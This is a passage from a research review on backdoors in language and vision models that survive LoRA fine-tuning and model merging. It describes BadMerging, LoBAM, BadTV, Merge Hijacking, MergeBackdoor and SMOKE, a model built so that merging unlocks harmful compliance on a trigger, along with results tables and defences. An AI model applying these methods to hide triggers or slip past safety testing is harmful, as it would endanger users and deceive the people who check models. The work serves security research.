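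These results are harder to interpret because the attack searches for trigger words that suit a particular frozen model. Such words may work partly by exploiting a weakness the model already has, as a jailbreak does. Yao and colleagues do not report testing the same words with a clean prompt, which would show how much the poisoned prompt contributes. Their payloads are also simpler than free text, although *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes an attack that uses prefix tuning to plant backdoors in summarisation and text generation.

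A soft prompt of 32 vectors for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 131,072 parameters, as many as a rank-16 LoRA adapter has for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Small size is a poor reason to trust an adapter, because a backdoor only has to link one feature of the input to one behaviour. The base model already has the other abilities the backdoor needs, including the ability to write the payload.

### Why a frozen base model keeps its backdoor

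If an attacker has poisoned the base model and the user trains an adapter on clean data, training never penalises the model's response to the trigger, because the trigger does not appear in that data. Full fine-tuning may still accidentally damage the backdoor by changing the weights responsible for it, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. LoRA freezes those weights, so the update it adds would have to cancel or outweigh their effect to disable the backdoor.

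Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, worked out when the correction outweighs the backdoor in a simplified model with a single linear layer. The correct label is certain to win on a triggered input if the scale of the correction, α/r, exceeds

s* = [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × (σ_W / σ_BA)

Here σ_W and σ_BA are the largest factors by which W and BA can stretch an input. The term ρ_bd measures how strongly the backdoor favours the wrong label, ρ_cl how strongly the correction favours the right one, and ρ_tr how much the trigger disturbs the correction. The formula requires ρ_cl to be greater than ρ_tr. Suppose W can stretch an input 50 times as much as BA, ρ_bd is 0.3, and ρ_cl − ρ_tr is 0.5. The threshold is then 0.6 × 50 = 30, whereas a typical adapter of rank 8 with α = 16 has a scale of 2.

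Luong and Chen therefore blame the small size and poor direction of LoRA's corrections more than their low rank. They measured the corrections in BERT and RoBERTa and found σ_BA far below σ_W in every layer. On LLaMA, they increased the scale of a finished adapter. The attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply. However, the largest scale, 128, also reduced accuracy on clean inputs, so a user cannot safely remove a backdoor just by increasing the adapter's scale.

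### How much of the backdoor survives

In an early study, *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, then tuned the poisoned models on clean data. The triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence and a particular sentence structure. The table gives the attack success rates after tuning on film reviews, when the attacker had used a dataset similar to the user's but not the same one. P-tuning v1 trains prompt vectors at the input, and P-tuning v2 trains them at every layer.

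| Base model | Trigger | Full tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| BERT | Sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| BERT | Structure | 67.9% | 79.3% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 80.8% |
| RoBERTa | Word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 43.8% |
| RoBERTa | Sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 66.3% |
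| RoBERTa | Structure | 58.5% | 71.1% | 80.6% | 72.7% | 66.4% |
| LLaMA | Word | 33.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| LLaMA | Sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| LLaMA | Structure | 47.2% | 70.9% | 95.1% | 87.0% | not tested |

Every PEFT method left more of the backdoor in place than full tuning did. P-tuning v2, which trains more parameters than P-tuning v1, removed more of the backdoor than v1 did, especially in RoBERTa. LoRA was better at removing backdoors triggered by sentence structure than other kinds. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ordinary training texts may contain the same structure as the trigger, in which case clean training would teach the model to respond to it correctly.

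Full tuning did not reliably remove the backdoors either. On customer reviews, it left LLaMA's backdoors working 90% to nearly 100% of the time. If the attacker had the user's exact film-review data, the sentence trigger in LLaMA still worked 99.7% of the time after full tuning, compared with 14.2% when the attacker did not have that exact data. In an exception that favoured PEFT, BERT's structural trigger on a grammar task worked 16% of the time after LoRA and 24% after full tuning.

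These results come from older models that classified text. Luong and Chen's 2026 comparison repeats many of the same figures for LoRA and full tuning, so it does not independently confirm them. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested newer but small models. Full fine-tuning on clean data reduced the success rate of a simple backdoor from 46% to zero in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 87% to 4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rate fell only from 100% to 70%.

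Cui and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive later training. They chose trigger words for which the gradients of the poisoned and clean examples pointed in similar directions, so that clean training would reinforce the payload. In the kernel analysis, by contrast, unrelated gradients made it easier to add a backdoor without disturbing normal behaviour. Their backdoor kept a success rate of at least 99% in all three models, even after further training on maths and programming, as long as the user mixed in clean examples of the original task.

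Without those examples, full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced the rate to 67%. Freezing part of the model kept the rate at 100%, but the partly frozen model also learned less of the new task, scoring only 9.8% on programming compared with 45.8% after full fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues did not test LoRA, so their result supports the general argument about frozen weights but does not show how well an adapter performs.

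A backdoored base model also undermines some methods for cleaning adapters. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), for example, looks for suspicious changes by comparing the adapted model with a base model it assumes is safe.

### Using confidence to find triggered inputs

Zhao and colleagues used the backdoor's persistence to build a defence, the Poisoned Sample Identification Module (PSIM). The defender makes a second copy of the poisoned model and trains it with PEFT on clean texts with random labels. This training gives the copy low confidence on ordinary inputs, near 50% when there are two labels, but the surviving backdoor still produces high confidence in the attacker's label on triggered inputs. The defender rejects any input on which the copy's confidence exceeds a threshold, usually 70%, and sends the rest to the normally tuned model.

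On film reviews, PSIM cut the success rate of the word and sentence triggers in LLaMA with LoRA from 100% to zero, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than two points. It was weaker against structural triggers, whose success rate on customer reviews was still 59% in LLaMA with LoRA and 61% with prompt tuning. On the grammar task with BERT and LoRA, PSIM almost eliminated the sentence backdoor but reduced accuracy from 81% to 71%.

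The method assumes that training on random labels destroys confidence on ordinary inputs but leaves the link between trigger and label intact. An attacker could try to defeat the method by training the backdoor to produce only moderate confidence. The method also assumes a short list of possible labels, but a chatbot's answers don't come from such a list, and a model can be highly confident in the next word of a harmless sentence because the wording is predictable.

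## Backdoors that survive merging

A backdoor in a frozen base model stays at full strength, but merging weakens a backdoor in a fine-tuned checkpoint because the merging coefficient scales down all of the attacker's changes. To make the backdoor survive, the attacker has to compensate for a coefficient that someone else will choose later.

### How merging dilutes a backdoor

Suppose a model picks whichever output has the highest score. On a typical input, the attacker's target output trails the correct one by 4 points, and the poisoned task vector adds 6 points to the target's score when the trigger is present. At a coefficient of 1, the target wins by 2 points and the backdoor activates. At a coefficient of 0.3, the target gains 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points and still loses. The backdoor works only if the coefficient is above 4/6, or about 0.67.

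If the attacker amplifies the effect 3.5 times before publishing the model, the gain at a coefficient of 0.3 becomes 0.3 × 3.5 × 6 = 6.3 points, and the backdoor fires again. But averaging ten models gives each a coefficient of 0.1, so the amplified backdoor adds only 2.1 points and fails. Defenders can deliberately lower the coefficient by merging in clean models.

Real networks are more complicated than the example. The gap varies between inputs, so a lower coefficient may disable the backdoor on some inputs but not others. The other models in the merge also change the scores. The effect of a weight change is not proportional to its size, because the change acts through many non-linear layers. Amplification can also damage the model's ordinary behaviour.

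### A trigger for every coefficient

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues designed BadMerging, the first backdoor attack made for merging. They worked with CLIP, a model that turns images and written labels into lists of numbers called features. CLIP gives an image the label whose features are most similar to the image's. Contributors fine-tune only the part that processes images and leave the part that processes labels frozen, so the label "stop sign" has the same features in every contributor's model.

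Zhang and colleagues first merged six models, one of which carried a backdoor from one of four earlier attacks. Before merging, three of the attacks succeeded 100% of the time and the fourth 89%. After merging, three of the four succeeded less than 9% of the time. The other, which adjusts its trigger during training, succeeded 3% to 28% of the time, depending on the merging method. Zhang and colleagues summarise the results as below 20%, which is slightly too low for that attack.

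In BadMerging, the attacker tries to make the trigger work at both ends of the range of merging coefficients. At 0, the attacker's model contributes nothing, so the attacker looks for a small image pattern that pushes the clean base model towards the target label. At 1, the attacker's model contributes fully, so the attacker fine-tunes it to respond to the same pattern. As the coefficient rises from 0 to 1, the features of a triggered image change gradually. If the features at both ends are classified as the target label, those in between probably are too.

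However, the boundary around a label is curved. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an image that gets the target label at 0 and at 1 but not at 0.3. They therefore added feature interpolation to the training. It mixes the triggered image's features from the two ends,

F = p · F_attacker + (1 − p) · F_base

where p is a proportion that changes at random during training. The training penalises the attacker's model whenever the mixture F does not get the target label. This prepares the backdoor for intermediate coefficients without the attacker having to know which one the victim will use.

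Both parts of the attack were necessary. When models were merged with Task Arithmetic and the backdoor targeted CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the attack succeeded 18% of the time with the specially chosen pattern alone and 22% with feature interpolation and an ordinary pattern, but 98% with both parts. The full attack succeeded at least 96% of the time across two datasets and five merging methods. The backdoored merged model had an average accuracy of 76.4%, compared with 76.5% for a merge of clean models, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the attack.

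### Why unrelated models interfere so little

The attacker does not know which other models the victim will merge, but Zhang and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks point in almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, averaged 0.042, corresponding to an angle of about 88 degrees. Adding the other task vectors therefore neither reinforces nor cancels much of the attacker's, and the attacker can use the public base model as a stand-in for the unknown merge when searching for a pattern.

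Two changes with near-zero cosine similarity can still alter each other's effects, because both act through the same non-linear network. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of merged models from two to eight, BadMerging's success rate fell from 100% to 92.5%. The coefficient stayed the same, so the extra models must have caused the decline by interfering with the backdoor.

Models trained for the same task interfere much more. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) measured cosine similarities of 0.54 to 0.56 between such models' task vectors. When they merged six models, using the same coefficient throughout, with CIFAR100 as the attacker's task, BadMerging succeeded 99.9% of the time if the other five models had different tasks, but only 35% of the time if all six shared the task. On ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs, the success rate fell only from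 99.9% to 97%. In merges of ten models for the same task, which also used a smaller coefficient, the success rates were 27% on CIFAR100 and 84% on ImageNet100.

### Attacking somebody else's task

An attacker can target the task their own model performs or one that another contributor's model performs. Zhang and colleagues call these on-task and off-task attacks, respectively. For example, if an attacker contributes a model that recognises everyday objects and another contributor supplies one that reads traffic signs, an off-task attack could use a trigger to make the merged model label a speed-limit sign as a stop sign.

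An off-task attacker knows the target label and has a few pictures of it, but lacks the other labels and images. CLIP's frozen text encoder makes up for much of this missing information, because the attacker can use it to calculate the features of a label such as "stop sign" in advance. During training, the attacker uses random words in place of the unknown labels. These attacks succeeded 89% to nearly 100% of the time. They were slightly weaker when the task was classifying car models or traffic signs, where many labels have similar meanings and therefore similar features.

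BadMerging succeeds partly because of a weakness in the base model. Pawlak and colleagues distinguish inherent triggers, which exploit weaknesses already in the base model, from injected triggers, which work only because someone trained a model to respond to them. They found that BadMerging's trigger, which is inherent, could work even when every model in the merge was clean. In Zhang and colleagues' on-task experiments, the trigger pattern without the trained backdoor succeeded 11% to 52% of the time after merging. Removing the poisoned checkpoint would therefore weaken the attack but might not stop it.

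### Amplifying the backdoor vector

A more direct answer to dilution is to amplify the backdoor, which requires separating it from the model's useful skills. Pawlak and colleagues define the backdoor vector as the weights of a backdoored fine-tuned model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task:

β = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

The attacker's task vector is then the clean task vector plus β. A defence paper, *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), splits the attacker's vector the same way. Users cannot calculate β directly because they lack the clean model. When Pawlak and colleagues added β to a clean image model at increasing strength, the attack success rate rose steeply while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. This fits the idea that the backdoor must cross a threshold.

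Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoBAM*, used this idea for an attacker who has the resources only for LoRA. BadMerging succeeded about 98% of the time against their merged CLIP models with full fine-tuning, but only 47% to 59% of the time on-task and 30% to 42% off-task with LoRA at ranks from 4 to 16. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to the small size of LoRA's weight changes. Full fine-tuning had moved the weights between 16 and 47 times as far from the base model, so the LoRA backdoor was much weaker before merging.

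In LoBAM, the attacker trains one malicious and one clean LoRA model, multiplies the difference between them by an amplification factor, and adds the result to the clean model. This strengthens the backdoor component and leaves the clean model's task vector at its normal size. The attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time with simple averaging, Task Arithmetic and TIES, and 71% to 90% of the time with AdaMerging, which learns a separate coefficient for each model or layer.

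Yin and colleagues also tried multiplying all of the malicious model's weights. The success rate fell below 1% once the factor exceeded 2, which they attribute to amplifying the weights indiscriminately. That explanation is reasonable, but the experiment also multiplied the weights inherited from the base model, which would disrupt almost any network. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen if an attacker amplified the whole task vector but not the base weights.

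A platform could look for amplified models by measuring each model's distance from the base model. At moderate amplification, LoBAM's models were 35 to 57 units from the base, compared with 62 for an ordinary fully fine-tuned model, so this check would have missed them. It would probably work better on files presented as LoRA adapters, because the malicious LoRA models were only 4 to 9 units away before amplification. Very strong amplification moved the model 158 units, far enough to stand out in either comparison.

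Pawlak and colleagues found another way to strengthen β. They combined several backdoor vectors for the same attack and kept only the weights that all of them changed in the same direction. In merges of ten CIFAR100 models, this raised BadMerging's success rate from 27% to 97%. In merges of six models for the same task, it raised the success rate of BadNets, the classic attack that trains a model on images with a fixed trigger, from below 1% to 100%. Averaging the backdoor vectors gave almost no improvement. However, their method sums the vectors instead of averaging them, so some of the gain may come from amplification. When they summed the vectors but kept a random selection of weights, BadMerging reached only 36%, which suggests that agreement in direction also matters.

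### Task vectors that users may subtract

Users can also subtract a task vector to remove a skill or habit from a model, as Ilharco and colleagues did with toxic comments. Subtraction reverses the effect of an ordinary backdoor. In the earlier example, adding the task vector at full strength raises the target's score by 6 points, so subtracting it lowers the score by 6 and leaves the target 10 points behind. An attacker who does not know whether users will add or subtract therefore needs a backdoor for each case.

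Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BADTV*, put both into one task vector:

τ = α₁τ₁ − α₂τ₂

The combined vector is τ = α₁τ₁ − α₂τ₂, where τ₁ and τ₂ are task vectors with different backdoors, and α₁ and α₂ set their strengths. Adding τ switches on the first backdoor. Subtracting it gives −α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂, which switches on the second. Hsu and colleagues first tried to train a single vector for both uses, but the training error did not fall. They also averaged two separately trained vectors, which produced no working backdoor.

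The two backdoors must not cancel each other. Hsu and colleagues gave them different triggers and, in most experiments, different target labels, which made their effects on the model's outputs almost uncorrelated. They trained τ₁ on clean and poisoned examples but τ₂ only on poisoned examples. If τ₂ had contained the advertised skill, subtracting τ₂ to compute τ would have removed some of that skill.

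On five language models and five text-classification tasks, with a tenth of the training examples poisoned, the attack succeeded 93% to nearly 100% of the time after addition and 92% to nearly 100% of the time after subtraction. Success rates were similarly high in most image experiments.

The results for subtraction are less convincing than they look, because training on poisoned examples alone can teach a model to give every input the target label, with or without the trigger. In several tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy after subtraction was exactly 11.35%, the score a model gets by calling every image a one, since 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are ones. Hsu and colleagues treat the low accuracy as successful forgetting, but the high attack success rates after subtraction mean little without the rate at which untriggered inputs also get the target label. The results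 for addition do not have this problem, because accuracy on clean inputs stayed high.

Dilution also weakened BadTV. When the victim's image model already included three other tasks, the attack's success rate fell to 14% and 12% for two types of backdoor. With seven other tasks, most types became much weaker. Lowering the coefficient to 0.2 also weakened the attack, but it reduced the model's ordinary accuracy too.

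### Merge Hijacking in language models

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) adapted these ideas to language models in *Merge Hijacking*. Their attack has four steps, and they tested what each contributes using Llama-3-8B.

The attacker first obtains a backdoor vector that isn't tied to one task. They fine-tune one copy of the base model on a clean mixture of tasks and another on a poisoned version of the same mixture, then subtract the clean copy's weights from the poisoned copy's. This largely cancels the skills that both copies learned. The final attack succeeded about 87% of the time with one task in the mixture and 100% of the time with four.

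The second step removes noise. Two training runs differ in many small ways unrelated to the trigger, and amplifying those differences would disturb the merged model. The attacker therefore sets some entries of the backdoor vector to zero, favouring small ones, and enlarges the rest to compensate, much as DARE does. Without this step, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to about 33%, and accuracy fell on every task.

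The third step amplifies the cleaned-up vector to counteract dilution, then adds it to the base model. Too much amplification damages the merged model. On one task, accuracy fell from about 85% to 70% at the highest strength. Without amplification, the backdoor never worked on the attacker's own task but worked every time on two other contributors' tasks. Dilution alone does not explain this difference, because the same coefficient reduces the backdoor on all three tasks.

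In the fourth step, the attacker fine-tunes the result on the task they will advertise, so that the published model is useful. Some of the training examples are poisoned, which keeps this step from weakening the backdoor. Leaving the step out did not reduce the success rate, but it lowered accuracy on the three tasks by 4 to 12 points.

The main experiment merged three models. The attacker's model detected whether two sentences had the same meaning. Of the other two, one detected whether a sentence answered a question and the other whether a tweet was hateful. Yuan and colleagues merged them with Task Arithmetic, DARE, Model Breadcrumbs and DELLA. Model Breadcrumbs discards the largest and smallest changes, and DELLA is a version of DARE that drops small changes more often. The table gives the range of results across the four methods, with LoBAM at two strengths.

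| Attack | Attack success rate | Accuracy on same meaning (attacker's task) | Accuracy on question answering | Accuracy on hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76–78% | 84–85% | 85–86% |
| BadNets | 0% | 68–69% | 82–84% | 81–86% |
| BadMerging | 0% | 67% | 82–83% | 80–86% |
| LoBAM, weaker | 0–0.4% | 53–55% | 80–84% | 77–83% |
| LoBAM, stronger | 100% | 50–51% | 71–84% | 61–80% |
| Merge Hijacking | 91.8–100% | 74–75% | 83–85% | 85–86% |

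Merge Hijacking was the only attack that combined a high success rate with nearly normal accuracy. It did worst with Model Breadcrumbs, perhaps because that method discards the largest changes, which an amplified backdoor is likely to rely on. The payload was a fixed word that is never a correct answer, so every accidental activation would have counted as an error. The nearly normal accuracy therefore shows that the backdoor seldom fired without the trigger.

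The stronger version of LoBAM matched Merge Hijacking's success rate but badly damaged the merged model. The model a LoBAM attacker would publish was even worse, scoring 0% on its own task, so a user who tested it would have no reason to merge it. Merge Hijacking's published model scored 80.8%, the same as a clean one. These tests used language models, however, and Yin and colleagues had designed LoBAM for CLIP.

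The zeros for BadNets and BadMerging have different causes. BadNets worked 100% of the time before merging and never afterwards, as expected if merging dilutes the backdoor. BadMerging did not work even before merging, so we can't tell from its result whether it would survive. Yuan and colleagues had also left out BadMerging's search for a suitable trigger, which is half of the attack. A fair comparison would need a version of BadMerging that works on language models before merging.

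Merge Hijacking succeeded 89% to 100% of the time on Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B. On Llama-3-8B, its success rate stayed at 100% as the number of merged tasks rose from two to six. When Yuan and colleagues merged a malicious model with publicly available maths models, including one from NVIDIA, the rate was 81% on sentence meaning and 77% on maths problems. Those merges are closer to what real users do, so the lower figures may be a better guide to the practical risk.

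The type of trigger also mattered. A rare word worked every time, a full sentence about 87% of the time, a grammatical structure 78% and a pair of symbols about 55%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that sentences and grammatical structures add meaning that interferes with the backdoor.

### Tests against three defences

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) notes that BadMerging depends on a patch in the image and Merge Hijacking on particular words, and that many defences look for such visible triggers in the input. Yuan and colleagues tested one defence that changes the input, one that changes the output and one that changes the model.

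The first defence was paraphrasing, in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, reworded each input before the merged model processed it. The attack success rate fell from 100% to between 38% and 45%, and accuracy dropped by less than two points. The defence failed when the paraphrase kept the trigger word. It was also slow, taking 288 minutes for 3,000 texts.

The second defence, CleanGen, compares the model's output with a reference model's during generation and replaces suspicious tokens with the reference model's choice. It cut the success rate of the fixed-word payload to zero. Yuan and colleagues then changed the payload so that the trigger made the model give a wrong but valid label, and the attack still succeeded 70% to 72% of the time. A wrong label looks much less suspicious than an irrelevant word because a clean model might give it too.

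With the fixed-word payload, CleanGen also reduced accuracy from 74% to 65% on sentence meaning, from 85% to 59% on question answering and from 85% to 57% on hateful tweets. Some of this drop may have occurred because Yuan and colleagues had fine-tuned the reference model to sort news articles, so its replacement tokens were often poor answers to the other tasks. A better reference model might reduce accuracy less, but someone who merges models to gain a new combination of skills is unlikely to have a trusted model that already has them all.

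The third defence, fine-pruning, trains the merged model briefly on clean examples and then removes some of its weights. The backdoor still worked 100% of the time after both stages. Similarly, clean training often left the backdoor working in the experiments on poisoned base models. But Yuan and colleagues used only 100 examples from each task to test fine-pruning, so their test does not rule out a larger effect from longer training.

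### Fixed payloads and open-ended answers

Nearly all the evidence that backdoors survive merging concerns wrong labels or fixed outputs. Yuan and colleagues tested their attack on maths problems and programming, where it succeeded 97% and 93% of the time respectively, but it still replaced the solution with a fixed output. The model did not have to write a plausible but incorrect proof or a working program with a hidden flaw.

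A fixed word is an easy payload because the trigger only has to raise the score of the same few tokens each time. Complying with harmful requests is harder because the model must give a different answer to each request and avoid refusing partway through. If the other models in the merge have had safety training, their task vectors may also strengthen the refusals that the backdoor has to overcome. Even fixed payloads became less reliable as they got longer, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the merged models' tendency to give short answers that cut off the longer payloads.

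Chen and colleagues, whose own attack stays inactive until merging, adapted Merge Hijacking to make models comply with harmful requests. After merging, the adapted attack succeeded at most 47% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and never on Qwen-3.5-9B. With Task Arithmetic, adding a third model to the merge cut the rate from 47% to 5% on Llama and to below 1% on Gemma.

This experiment did not cleanly test whether such a backdoor survives merging. Chen and colleagues adapted the backdoor as a comparison for their own attack, so they also trained it to be partly hidden before merging. Before any merge, it worked only 48% of the time on Llama, 35% on Gemma and 2.5% on Qwen. The zero on Qwen therefore mostly reflects a failure to plant the backdoor. On Gemma, one merge raised the success rate from 35% to 47%.

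In the *LoRATK* experiments, an attacker merged backdoors into useful adapters. The attacks had high success rates, and their payloads included harmful compliance. But the attacker carried out the merge and could check the result before publishing it. None of these studies cleanly tests whether a harmful-compliance payload can survive a merge that somebody else designs, with coefficients and safety-trained models the attacker has never seen.

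## Backdoors that appear only after merging

A merging-conditional backdoor stays inactive until somebody merges the model. A tester who happened to try the trigger before the merge would therefore miss it, although the same test would find a merging-resistant backdoor.

Merging-conditional attacks differ in how many of the merged models the attacker controls. In a multi-sided attack, the attacker makes several models that form a backdoor when a victim merges them together. In a one-sided attack, the attacker makes one model, which forms a backdoor when the victim merges it with clean models the attacker has never seen. The terms come from Chen and colleagues, who developed the one-sided version.

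### How harmless models can combine into a backdoor

A merged model does not always behave like something in between the original models, even though merging only adds or averages their weights. A model's output does not change in proportion to its weights, because a neural network passes its input through one layer after another, which in effect multiplies the weights of early layers by those of later ones.

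Suppose the strength of a payload is u × v, where u is a weight in an early layer that responds to the trigger and v is a weight in a later layer that produces the payload. Both are 0 in the base model. One published model has u = 2 and v = 0, and another has u = 0 and v = 2, so the payload has zero strength in each. Averaging the two models gives u = 1 and v = 1, so the strength is 1. Adding both task vectors to the base model at full strength gives u = 2 and v = 2, so the strength is 4. Testing either model alone would not reveal the backdoor, because neither contains the whole mechanism.

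Real networks are far less tidy, but Wang, Wang and colleagues achieved the same effect in them with a multi-sided attack called MergeBackdoor (*From Purity to Peril*, 2025). They trained the attacker's models together so that each separate model ignored the trigger and labelled inputs correctly, while the merged model gave the attacker's label whenever the trigger was present. The separate models, and the merged model on clean inputs, also had to be about as accurate as normally trained models.

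The experiments used an image classifier (ViT), a text classifier (BERT) and two language models (LLaMA2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B). For the language models, the attacker's parts were adapters. The 12 datasets, six of images and six of text, included traffic signs, handwritten digits, film reviews and news articles. Wang and colleagues merged the models with simple averaging, Task Arithmetic, TIES and DARE.

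Before merging, the attack success rate was no better than random guessing, and after merging it reached nearly 100%. Random guessing can still give a fairly high rate when there are few labels. A clean model would score about 50% with two equally common labels, because half of the inputs already have the attacker's label, and about 10% with ten.

Wang and colleagues found that, across a range of merging settings, the backdoor worked whenever the merged model still performed its ordinary tasks well. It also survived when the victim added more models to the merge. However, the backdoor made the model output a fixed label, so these results do not show whether a multi-sided attack could make a chatbot answer harmful requests.

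### Would one victim merge every part?

The main practical obstacle for MergeBackdoor is that the victim has to choose all of the attacker's models. A user who picked three models at random from the 427 compatible checkpoints that Ilharco and colleagues found on Hugging Face would have about a 1 in 142 chance of including one particular model and about a 1 in 30,000 chance of including two particular models.

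An attacker can influence which models users merge. Someone who publishes a maths model and a coding model built on the same base can recommend merging them and report the merged model's good scores on ordinary tasks. Users of image generators also routinely combine adapters, and LoRango, an attack on those generators, uses a matched pair. The attacker could instead publish the merged model, but that file would contain a working backdoor, so the attacker would gain nothing from hiding it in the separate models.

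A multi-sided attack therefore suits an attacker who can persuade people to use a set of models together, but it is a poor way to reach users who assemble their own merges from many sources. SMOKE, the one-sided attack of Chen and colleagues, is better suited to those users.

### A model just inside the boundary

In the scenario for SMOKE, the attacker publishes a language model as a safety specialist, trained to refuse harmful requests more reliably. A platform checks it and finds that it refuses harmful requests with and without the trigger. A developer then merges it with another model, such as a coding model, to make the combination safer. The merged model still refuses most harmful requests, but it answers them when they contain the trigger.

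A model's weights together define one point in a space with a dimension for every weight. At some points, which form the safe region, the model refuses a harmful request that contains the trigger. At others it answers. Chen and colleagues train the attacker's model to lie just inside the edge of the safe region, at a point where many different merges would push it out.

Suppose a model scores refusing and answering a harmful request, then does whichever scores higher. In an ordinary safety-trained model, refusing leads by 8 points with or without the trigger. In the attacker's model, refusing leads by 8 points without the trigger but by only 1 point with it. The model refuses in both cases, so a tester sees no difference. If merging lowers both leads by 3 points, refusing still leads by 5 points without the trigger but trails by 2 with it, so the merged model answers only the triggered requests.

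The other models can all be benign and safe. Their trainers never saw the trigger, so nothing in their task vectors specifically preserves refusals of triggered requests.

The merging coefficient matters too. If τ_adv is the attacker's task vector and the victim uses Task Arithmetic with coefficient λ, the merged model differs from the attacker's model by

ν = (λ − 1)τ_adv + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

where τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the honest task vectors. At λ = 1, the first term is zero and the honest models cause the entire shift. At lower values, the first term pulls the merged model back towards the base model, which has no backdoor. SMOKE should therefore fail once the coefficient is low enough.

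### What the existence theorem proves

Chen and colleagues support the geometric picture with a theorem. Let L measure how far a model is from refusing a triggered request, so that the safe region contains all weights for which L is below some threshold. The theorem assumes that there is a point θ_b on the boundary and a possible merging shift ν for which

∇L(θ_b) · ν > 0

meaning that a small step from θ_b in the direction of ν makes the model less safe. It concludes that some model is safe by itself but unsafe after the shift. The proof starts at the boundary, takes a small step backwards along ν to reach a safe point, and then moves forwards across the boundary.

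The theorem assumes that some merge pushes some model out of the safe region, so it is hardly surprising that a suitable starting point exists. The theorem's starting point also only has to work for one known shift, whereas a one-sided attacker needs one model that works for many unknown shifts.

Another limitation is that L covers only triggered requests, so a model that loses all of its safety training after merging would satisfy the theorem without having a backdoor. The proof also uses the slope at the boundary to predict where a full merging step will end. A slope describes only very small steps, and L could rise above the threshold and fall again before the step is complete. The argument works if the step is short enough, but actual merges may take longer steps.

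According to the theorem's second part, the attacker's model is no farther from the boundary than the longest allowed shift. This follows from the definition of distance, since a shift cannot cross a boundary that is farther away than the shift is long. The same is true of an honest developer's model that happens to become unsafe after merging. The theorem does not show that the attacker's model is unusually close to the boundary, because it gives no numerical value for the length of the shift.

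A further theorem gives an upper limit on the backdoor's average error in merges the attacker has not seen. It assumes that the other models shift the weights in a limited number of independent directions, and that real merges are on average no harder for the attacker than the difficult ones simulated in training. Both assumptions are plausible for some merges, but the evidence that the attack works comes from the experiments.

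### How well SMOKE works

Chen and colleagues tested SMOKE on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3.5-9B. For each, they merged the attacker's model with one or two honest models using Task Arithmetic, TIES and DARE. The honest models for Llama and Gemma specialised in coding and in multiple languages. The test used 120 harmful requests held out from training, so each counts for 0.8 percentage points.

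Before merging, none of the attacker's three models answered any request, with or without the trigger. The table gives the range of attack success rates after merging, across the three methods and both sizes of merge. Chen and colleagues counted successes in two ways. The keyword method counts every answer without a typical refusal phrase, and the other method asks GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, whether the answer is harmful.

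| Base model | Keywords, no trigger | Keywords, trigger | GPT-5.4, no trigger | GPT-5.4, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3–17.5% | 90.8–94.2% | 10.0–18.3% | 75.8–80.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.5–4.2% | 85.8–89.2% | 1.7–33.3% | 71.7–83.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0% | 93.3–95.8% | 0% | 81.7–85.8% |

When Chen and colleagues replaced the attacker's model with the clean base model, the success rate with the trigger never exceeded 7%, so the trigger phrase is not simply a jailbreak that works on any model.

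With the trigger, the GPT-5.4 rates are lower than the keyword rates because some answers neither refuse nor provide anything harmful. Without the trigger, the two methods disagree most about Gemma merged with TIES, where the keyword rate is 4% and the GPT-5.4 rate is 32% to 33%. One likely reason is that the list of refusal phrases includes common words such as "never" and "is not", so a harmful answer containing one counts as a refusal. By the GPT-5.4 measure, this merged model gained a backdoor and also lost much of its general safety. The Qwen results are the clearest because the model refused every request without the trigger by both measures.

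On Llama, the attack also worked with a single word or a longer text as the trigger, and on two other collections of harmful requests. Merged models answered 97% to 99% of the requests in MaliciousInstruct with the trigger and 25% to 37% without it. On HarmBench, they answered 94% to 95% with the trigger and about 30% without it. Some of the answers given without the trigger may have nothing to do with the attack, since a merge of the two honest models failed about 26% of the time in a separate test of Llama on HarmBench.

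In that separate test, adding the attacker's model to the merge raised the HarmBench safety score from 73.8% to 83.3%. The coding score fell from 78.3% to 71.6%, and the multilingual score fell by about one point. A developer who wanted a safer model might accept these losses and take the higher safety score as evidence of a good choice.

Chen and colleagues also tested a version of Merge Hijacking in which they changed only the target, from a fixed word to compliance with harmful requests. After a merge with one honest model, the Llama and Gemma versions answered 73% to 93% of triggered requests and at most 8% of those without the trigger. Adding a second honest model cut the triggered rate to between 0% and 7% with Task Arithmetic and DARE, but it stayed at 92% with TIES. So a harmful-compliance backdoor can survive some merges that the attacker did not design. But before merging, these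 models answered about 60% of harmful requests without the trigger, so even a quick safety test would have exposed them.

### When merging fails to activate the backdoor

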